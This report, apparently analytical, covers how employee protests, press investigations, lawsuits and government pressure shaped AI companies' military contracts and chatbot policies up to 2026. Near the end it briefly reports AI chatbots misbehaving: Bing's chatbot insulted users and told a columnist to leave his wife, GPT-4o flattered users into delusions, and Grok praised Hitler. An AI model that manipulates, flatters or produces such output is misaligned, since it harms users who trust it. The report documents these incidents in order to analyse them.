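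Journalists revealed the contract in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel it and to renounce "warfare technology", partly because the work put the company's reputation at risk. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter. The Intercept counted nearly a dozen resignations, while The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports at least twelve.

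Executives told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked messages showed they expected the work to grow to $250 million a year and lead to other defence contracts. On 1 June, the head of Google's cloud business announced that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019, so Google still finished the work it had agreed to do. Even $250 million would have been only about 0.2% of Google's revenue that year, so the company gave up little in the short term.

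Google then published AI principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons mainly meant to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In October 2018 it dropped out of bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying that the work might conflict with the principles and that the company lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

A leak prompted Google's decision on Maven, and the threat of losing staff probably held the company to it. Most employees would not have known there was anything to protest without the leak. If they had not protested, Google would have faced only some critical articles and a letter from academics, which it could probably have withstood.

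### Google's return to military work

In December 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of its AI lab Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. By March 2026 Google was supplying AI agents to the Pentagon's three million staff for unclassified tasks such as summarising meetings and drawing up budgets.

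Google also became less tolerant of protest. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In April 2024, employees occupied Google offices in New York and California because they feared the services would help Israel's military. Google had some of them arrested and fired 28 people within days. Organisers later put the number fired at about 50. Google said the protesters had disrupted their colleagues' work, and it kept the contract.

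Google could not easily have dropped Nimbus even if it had wanted to. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars Google and Amazon from shutting down their services or denying them to particular parts of the Israeli government. Israeli officials wanted such terms because they feared that employees or shareholders would press the companies to withdraw, according to Guardian extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*. A customer that expects protests can therefore use the contract to make withdrawal harder, and contract law then works against restraint.

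Google did withdraw from one military project in this period, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that would let commanders control swarms of drones by voice. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew on 11 February 2026, after its proposal had succeeded and after an internal ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of resources. The company had set up internal ethics reviews after Maven, so the 2018 protest may still have been restraining it eight years later. Google kept the withdrawal quiet until reporters found out in April, so it was not trying to win public approval.

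### The classified agreement of 2026

On 27 April 2026, Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai in a letter to refuse all classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports more than 600 signatures, including over 20 from directors and vice presidents. Google signed a classified agreement at four o'clock that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

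The agreement lets the Pentagon connect its own software to Google's Gemini models and use them for "any lawful government purpose". It states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* points out that this wording is advisory and that nobody has defined "appropriate". The government can ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use.

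The employees mainly objected that Google could not see what happened on classified networks, which are cut off from the internet. They argued in their letter that only a refusal could guarantee that Google's AI would not contribute to surveillance or autonomous killing. That is a strong argument against relying on usage rules alone. But refusing all classified work would also rule out uses that few of the signatories would mind, such as defending military computers against hackers.

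Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the letter grew to about a thousand names after the agreement. Google did not change course. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told staff that the company was proud to work with the military and would continue.

### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent the two months before the agreement trying to prevent it. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) explains that he did not think Google would care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned. He thought a few people who were hard to replace could have more influence, and he concentrated on one of them, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind itself had all signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

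Turner collected about 250 signatures from Google's AI researchers on a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a rival AI company that the Pentagon was punishing for refusing similar terms. Turner then suggested over lunch that Dean lead a new body to review military contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea.

Turner had also written a 25-page proposal with the help of legal experts. It would have banned targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of civilians, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body would have advised Dean and Pichai on contracts, and Google would have had to tell its AI staff each year if it had overruled the body's advice. Hassabis asked two senior policy employees to evaluate the proposal. They referred Turner to their staff, who told him to expect an answer in months. Google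 signed its agreement within weeks, and Turner never got an evaluation.

Turner left on 9 June. He believes that Dean could have stopped the agreement by threatening to resign, and infers from its weak terms that Dean never made the threat. This is a guess, because Turner was not in the room when Dean spoke to Pichai, and a threat might have failed. Dean left Google in August, but there is no public evidence that he left because of the agreement. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes other troubles at DeepMind that could also have led people to leave.

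The campaign may still have had some effect on the Pentagon. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported in March that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. The court brief added to their fear that the company might pull out again. Giving in to employees can thus damage a company's reputation with a military customer, and having done so before gave Google a reason to look dependable in 2026.

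### Other resignations

René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, resigned in June over the Pentagon agreement and what he saw as a wider loss of principle, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the agreement became public, and formally resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to Google's contracts with both the American and Israeli militaries. Later in October, the BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to.

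Google kept the agreement, but Liguori won a concession. She published her employment contract, which forbade her to disparage the company for the rest of her life. In November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce this clause against former employees who criticised it. This could make future protests easier, because people who leave over a secret project will have less reason to fear a lawsuit if they criticise Google publicly.

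### Microsoft's two protests

In 2018 Microsoft signed a contract worth about $480 million to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets, which display information over the wearer's view of a battlefield. In February 2019 roughly 250 employees signed a letter demanding that Microsoft cancel the contract, saying they had not agreed to develop weapons. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. The protest did not stop the contract, and in 2021 the Army awarded Microsoft a follow-on contract worth up to $22 billion.

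Employees and reporters achieved more in 2025. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe since 2022. Lawfare explains that the unit had decided its own computers could not hold the calls of an entire population. Microsoft had already faced staff protests and an Associated Press investigation into its work for Israel's military, but in May 2025 it said it believed it had kept its human rights commitments.

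On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets published details of the phone-call archive. Microsoft's terms of service prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days after the reports, Microsoft (2025) announced that a law firm would review the allegations. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to the unit, including cloud storage and AI. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* reports that a dozen employees had been dismissed or arrested after protests.

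The timing suggests that the press investigation mattered most. Microsoft did not cut off the unit during months of protest, but did so seven weeks after reporters published specific evidence. The protests may have made that evidence harder to ignore. Microsoft had said that it could not inspect a customer's private data, so it depended on outsiders to discover that the unit was breaking its rules.

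Microsoft could act because its terms gave it grounds to withdraw the services, whereas Google had given up much of that freedom in the Nimbus contract. But Microsoft cut off only some services to one unit. The Israeli military remained a customer, and Smith said Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

### How many employees objected?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018 and about 190,000 at the start of 2026. Microsoft had about 140,000 in early 2019. Relative to the size of these workforces, the successful petition looks very different from the others.

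| Protest | Signatures | Share of workforce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | 4.7% | Google did not renew the contract |
| Microsoft, Army headsets, 2019 | About 250 | 0.2% | Microsoft kept the contract |
| Google, classified work, on the day of signing in 2026 | About 600 | 0.3% | Google signed |
| Google, classified work, a week later | About 1,000 | 0.5% | Google kept the agreement |

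The 2026 letter would have needed about 9,000 names to match the share of employees who signed the Maven petition. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because employees had months to sign that petition, while Google signed the classified agreement the day the letter arrived. Some staff did not know about the agreement because Google never announced it internally. A third of the first 580 signatories asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation, and the same fear may have kept others from signing.

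Counting signatures also gives each one equal weight. Twenty directors and vice presidents might matter more to Google than several hundred junior engineers, as Turner assumed. But they would have to be willing to leave, and signing a letter does not show that they are.

### Why did employees lose influence?

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, thinks layoffs have made it harder for technology workers to bargain. Companies want to spend money on AI instead of staff, and some believe AI can replace engineers. Employees who doubt that another company would hire them will think harder before resigning.

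This explanation fits ordinary engineers better than leading AI researchers. Steinhorn (2026) argues in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind's researchers are still hard to replace, and notes that the lab has not laid anyone off in years. If so, the staff with the most bargaining power mostly chose not to use it. Some may have agreed with the military work, and others may have thought they could do more good by staying.

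Google has also made protests harder to organise. According to Laura Nolan, it learned from Maven to restrict internal discussion, and closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. To find potential supporters, Turner had to write privately to people who had reacted to his messages with a heart.

Competition does not fully explain why Google made the agreement. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could say that its agreement was normal for the industry. But Google also faced competition in 2018, when it withdrew from Maven knowing that other large technology companies had wanted the contract and that one of them could replace it.

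The money at stake has grown a great deal. Maven was a $9 million contract, and Google had little other military business at the time. By 2026 Google had a share of the $9 billion cloud contract, and the Pentagon was asking Congress for $54.6 billion for a single autonomous-warfare group. Refusing classified work might have cost Google far more than one contract, especially if officials again concluded that they could not depend on the company.

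The government had also become willing to punish refusal. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which restricted its business with military contractors. Google had risked less in 2018, mainly the Maven work and some goodwill.

But government pressure cannot fully explain the reversal, because Google joined the cloud contract in 2022 and dropped its pledge in February 2025, before the Pentagon threatened anyone over these terms. Google seems to have wanted the business anyway, though it might have obtained more limits without the pressure. A smaller protest, a larger market and a less forgiving government all made refusal less likely, and one case cannot show which was decisive.

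### The case for military work

The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, compared the race to adopt AI with the development of nuclear weapons in the 1940s. American companies that refuse military contracts could put their own country at risk if their refusal gave an adversary's military a decisive advantage. Walker made a milder version of this argument in his memo to staff. TechYes' *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* quotes him as saying that engagement with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies".

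The Pentagon also argues that private companies should not dictate how the armed forces operate in wartime. Voters cannot remove Google's engineers the way they can remove a government, and it would be strange for a few thousand employees of one company to decide a country's defence policy. Nadella relied on the same idea when he replied to the headset protest.

Employees can answer that refusing to sell something is different from governing its use, and that companies are free to decline a democratic government's business. The argument from democracy is also weaker when the public does not know what the government is doing, as when it uses AI on a classified network. Turner accepts that Google might need to help democracies compete with authoritarian states, but says it could do so under a contract with enforceable limits.

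Better image recognition in a targeting aid such as Maven might help analysts avoid striking the wrong building. It might also let commanders approve more strikes in less time. Which effect is larger depends on how the military uses the software, which a supplier cannot check without access to the network.

### Did the military go without?

Project Maven continued after Google left. Google had given nine months' notice, which left plenty of time to change suppliers. The Intercept reported that in early 2019 Walker told staff another technology company would take over the work and use Google's basic cloud computing for some of it. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier. The data-analysis company Palantir became Maven's main contractor, and the Pentagon has since made the system a permanent part of its operations.

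The drone contest also went on without Google. Shopifreaks' *Google drops out of $100M Pentagon drone swarm contest after advancing* (2026) lists OpenAI, Palantir and xAI among the companies the Pentagon selected. Even Anthropic had submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Google's refusal kept the company out of the contest but probably did little to delay voice-controlled drones.

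Unit 8200 appears to have moved its archive before Microsoft cut it off. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes and says the unit hastily moved it out of the Netherlands after the August article. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions about this, so the destination is unconfirmed.

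If the data did go to Amazon, Microsoft's decision moved the unit to a supplier that had promised in the Nimbus contract not to cut off Israeli government customers, so the next protest would be less likely to succeed. Very few companies can store an archive of that size, and a joint refusal by all of them might have forced the unit to keep fewer recordings, but with one willing supplier left, the unit only had to move them.

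When another supplier takes over the work, it is harder to claim that these protests protected anyone from surveillance or attack. The US military kept its capability after Google left Maven, and as far as anyone has reported, Israeli intelligence kept its archive. Changing suppliers can still delay the customer and cost it money. The protests also had a point for the people involved, some of whom mainly wanted to stop contributing to the work themselves.

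### Could a union do better?

Some DeepMind employees are trying to gain a legal right to bargain with Google. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at the laboratory chose to seek recognition for their union and another, Unite. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the workers want Google to restore its old pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Because only union members voted, the result is weak evidence of what other staff think.

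Google did not recognise the unions voluntarily, so on 12 November they applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British public body that handles recognition disputes. If the committee finds enough support among the roughly 1,000 eligible staff, it can order a ballot, and Google would have to respect the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). On 1 December Steinhorn expected a vote soon and put the number of staff at 1,200.

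Union recognition might not give employees a say over military contracts. Steinhorn reports that Google says the unions could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law does limit compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more. The unions could still make a strike easier to organise. A strike would put more pressure on Google than a letter, but the unions would need members willing to stop work on Gemini.

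## What happens when the government wants fewer limits than the company?

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by using procurement law to bar Claude from Pentagon systems and contractors' military work, so the law penalized the company for its restraint.

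### What limits does the law set on autonomous weapons?

No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander could exercise that judgment by deciding where and for how long to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets.

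The department must test these weapons under realistic conditions and follow the law of war, which forbids attacks aimed at civilians. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before the armed forces receive them. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles don't need this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for an urgent military need.

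This is a form of prior approval, but the buyer grants it to itself. The head of the Pentagon can also change the directive without asking Congress, and might do so after the review the White House ordered. A company whose contract forbids only unlawful uses therefore relies partly on a rule its customer can rewrite.

International law has added little restraint so far. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement, and both the United States and Russia have opposed a binding treaty. The latest round of talks was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. At the end of the year, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force, so only the general law of war applied.

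### What does an "any lawful use" clause change?

An "any lawful use" clause lets a government customer use an AI model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's own policy forbids it. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put one in every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the law is the only limit on use, and the government's own lawyers are the first to interpret it.

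The clause matters most where the law is out of date. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers, often without a warrant. Analysts could never read all of this data, but an AI model could combine it into profiles of millions of people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

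Anthropic's limits were weaker than the dispute over them might suggest. Its policy for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The remaining bans were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

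### How did the dispute escalate?

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a wider deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

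Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, because the label implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while using the Act implied that it was essential.

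Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Yet the following morning one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

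Losing the contract alone would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million, but the company feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion. This was its own estimate in a lawsuit, but more than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the label, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

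Some of those customers were probably reacting to Hegseth's announcement rather than to the law. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains that government lawyers later described one of the labels to the court much more narrowly, saying it would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Officials can therefore impose a reputational penalty on a company for being too cautious, and that penalty can go well beyond their legal powers.

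### Why did two courts disagree?

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. Judge Rita Lin heard one case in San Francisco. The other went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

| | Label under section 3252 | Label under section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
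| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked the label | 8 April: the court left the label in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin struck it down | 25 September: the court upheld it, 2–1 |

Lin's March order also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott while the case continued. The D.C. Circuit was less willing to intervene. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm but gave more weight to the danger of a court managing the military's choice of AI during a war.

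In August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. Congress had passed that law to guard against hostile actors secretly tampering with military systems, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude during an operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

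She also concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public. In his memo justifying the label, Michael complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. After applying the label, the government discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cybersecurity. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could try to cripple Anthropic.

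The D.C. Circuit had a broader statute to apply, and in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. The restrictions Anthropic trains into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. But in one known example, described in Lin's order, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025 because they were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

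Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) also reports the majority's reasoning that Anthropic may have no "kill switch", but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use the same model for ever. Anthropic's good intentions did not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also thought Hegseth could reasonably make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

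Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deliberate, deceptive subversion, because the statute lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". Under a broader reading, she warned, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. Her concern seems justified. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the government could probably apply the label to almost any developer, and would have a reason to do so only when a company resisted.

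The difference between the statutes explains most of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, whereas Lin thought the company's public criticism was a substantial reason. She was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, which contained the clearest signs of retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion.

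On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to base a forecast on. The request was still pending in late November, and Anthropic entered December with one label struck down and the other in force. Civilian agencies could use Claude again, but the Pentagon could still exclude it from military work.

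### Should a supplier set limits on the military?

The Pentagon argues partly that a company's limits could cause problems during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a ban. An officer facing an incoming attack may have no time for that call. People could also disagree about what even a clear ban covers, such as whether "lethal autonomous warfare" includes a defensive system that fires without waiting for a person.

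Officials also cited a question about the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked a military contractor about Claude's role in it, and Michael took this as a sign that the company might cut off its software. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but the Pentagon could still reasonably ask what would happen if the company objected to a future one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

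The Pentagon also relies on the argument from democracy that Nadella made when Microsoft's staff protested. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the president and the Pentagon's chief must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". If suppliers each had their own rules, a commander might have to check a different company's policy for each tool. The law already forbids the worst abuses, and Congress can forbid more. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or develop weapons that operate without human involvement.

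Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. Its staff knew how Claude failed in tests, and a mistake by an autonomous weapon could kill the wrong people. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It also had no veto, because the Pentagon could buy a different model. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. On surveillance, Anthropic did not think a use was harmless just because Congress had not yet addressed it.

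The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to stop buying from Anthropic, but a much weaker one for ordering contractors to end even their civilian business with the company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government's position for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It is harder to settle whether a company may stay in the military's supply chain on its own terms. If the Pentagon had no interest in the two forbidden uses, the bans would have made little practical difference to it, though agreeing to them might have encouraged other suppliers to ask for more.

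### What did public anger change at OpenAI?

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement respected similar limits, but the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes". It barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Because Directive 3000.09 does not always require a person to approve an attack, this wording added little to existing rules.

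OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It would supply its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. A model that runs only in the cloud is harder to build into a drone that has to work without a connection. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he runs a rival company and was not a neutral judge.

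Many customers were angry. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that US removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day. The percentage is large partly because few people delete an app on a normal day, and it does not show how many paying customers left. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned a week after the announcement.

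Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI said it had agreed new terms with the Pentagon. These prohibited intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from brokers. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use the models.

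No law required the change, so this is a fairly clear case of scandal restraining a company. But the new terms concerned surveillance and left the weapons clause mostly unchanged. American users could imagine the government reading their data, while the people most at risk from an autonomous weapon are foreigners who have probably never been OpenAI customers. The result fits the economists' finding that companies lose more when they harm customers than when they harm strangers. The Pentagon may also have found it easier to give way on surveillance, which it said was already illegal.

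Google's agreement in April was looser, since its limits on both uses were only advisory. Anthropic's refusal therefore had a limited effect on what the military could do. The Pentagon lost a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities", but it soon had others with fewer contractual limits.

### Did the strike on Minab change anything?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's ban on Anthropic. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Palantir's Maven system. One strike that day hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

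Maven reportedly still used Claude at the time, because the Pentagon had only just begun to phase it out. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. His answer shows that a supplier may learn little about how its model is used, even after a disaster.

The cause is still disputed. Newsweek reported in November that officials blamed outdated intelligence, failure to heed warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the target list wrongly showed the school as a military site, analysts working without AI could have made the same mistake. But without software helping to produce so many targets, they might have had more time to check each one.

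The military says a person approves strikes. If a person approved this one, neither of Anthropic's bans would have prevented it. Directive 3000.09 would probably not have required a special review either, because Maven suggests targets but does not fire.

As far as is publicly known, the military has not reduced its use of AI for targeting because of the deaths. The Pentagon was removing Claude, but Trump had ordered the removal before the school was hit, and for a different reason. Neither Palantir nor any AI company is known to have withdrawn a product because of the strike.

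Uber stopped testing within a day of its crash in Tempe, and independent investigators later published a detailed account of what its software had done. The Pentagon, by contrast, investigates its own strikes, and by 26 November it had not released its findings on Minab. Without them, the public cannot tell how much blame Palantir, Anthropic or the officers involved deserve. The victims' families have little chance of obtaining the evidence through a lawsuit, because American law largely shields the armed forces and their contractors from claims over combat.

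## What do chatbot scandals change, and for how long?

Families who blame a chatbot for a death usually know more about what happened than the families in Minab, because the victim's account still holds the conversations. Since 2024, lawyers have used such conversations in lawsuits, and some of the strictest limits on chatbots have followed. A company facing only public anger often makes changes within days, but they tend to be inexpensive and sometimes do not last.

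### Before there was chatbot law

In March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter. The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) reports that in less than a day users taught it to post racist and homophobic messages. Microsoft promptly shut Tay down and apologised. No law required it to, so Microsoft was probably protecting its reputation, but it gave up little because Tay was an experiment that earned nothing.

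In November 2022, Meta took down the public demo of Galactica after three days. Galactica was a language model trained on scientific papers, and Meta offered it as a tool for summarising research. Scientists showed that it invented references and wrote confident nonsense, including an article about bears in space. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks after the demo came down. ChatGPT also invented facts, but OpenAI had warned users that it might be wrong, and few people demanded its withdrawal.

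When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had already built a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had let few outsiders try it. At a staff meeting that December, employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a start-up, so it had to move more cautiously. Executives rarely admit so plainly that concern for their company's reputation is delaying a product. But Google also had a profitable search business that a chatbot might disrupt, so reputation may not fully explain its caution.

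The caution lasted less than two more months. On 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. An advertisement for it contained an error about the James Webb space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that an employee who tried Bard had written "please do not launch". Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

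ChatGPT had made it riskier for Google to wait, because Google could now lose users to OpenAI or to Microsoft, which was adding OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. Mistakes had probably also become less damaging, since people were getting used to chatbots that make things up. Even the fall in Alphabet's shares gave Google little reason to slow down, because investors seemed to worry at least as much about Google falling behind as about the telescope error.

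Microsoft had abandoned Tay, but it kept Bing's new chatbot running through a scandal in 2023. In long conversations the chatbot insulted users, and it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose published the conversation on 16 February. The next day Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and fifty a day, explaining that long sessions could confuse the model. It began to loosen the limits four days later, and by that summer it allowed thirty questions per conversation. The law had hardly changed between the two scandals, but in 2023 Microsoft had a useful product and a chance to take customers from Google.

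Competition did not remove the restraint entirely. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from creating pictures of people after it had drawn Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian. The feature stayed off for six months. Google could accept this because Gemini's other functions kept working.

### The cases of 2025 and 2026

| Case | Harm alleged | Time until the company acted | Change | Did it last? |
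|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI lawsuits, from October 2024 | Suicide of a 14-year-old, and later other harm to minors | Same day for warnings, 372 days for a ban | No open-ended chat for under-18s | No known reversal |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery that encouraged delusions and dangerous decisions | 3 days after release | OpenAI restored the earlier version | Yes |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Praise of Hitler | Same day | xAI deleted posts and changed Grok's instructions | Grok was posting text again within days |
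| Meta's rules on children, August 2025 | Permission for romantic conversations with children | 15 days after the press report | Chatbots trained to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | No known reversal, and Meta went further in January 2026 |
| Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | Suicide of a 16-year-old | 34 days after the lawsuit | Optional parental controls | Yes |
| Grok's images, from December 2025 | Sexualised images of real people, including children | 15 days for the first limit, 20 for the second | Fewer users could make images, then nobody could undress real people | Partly |
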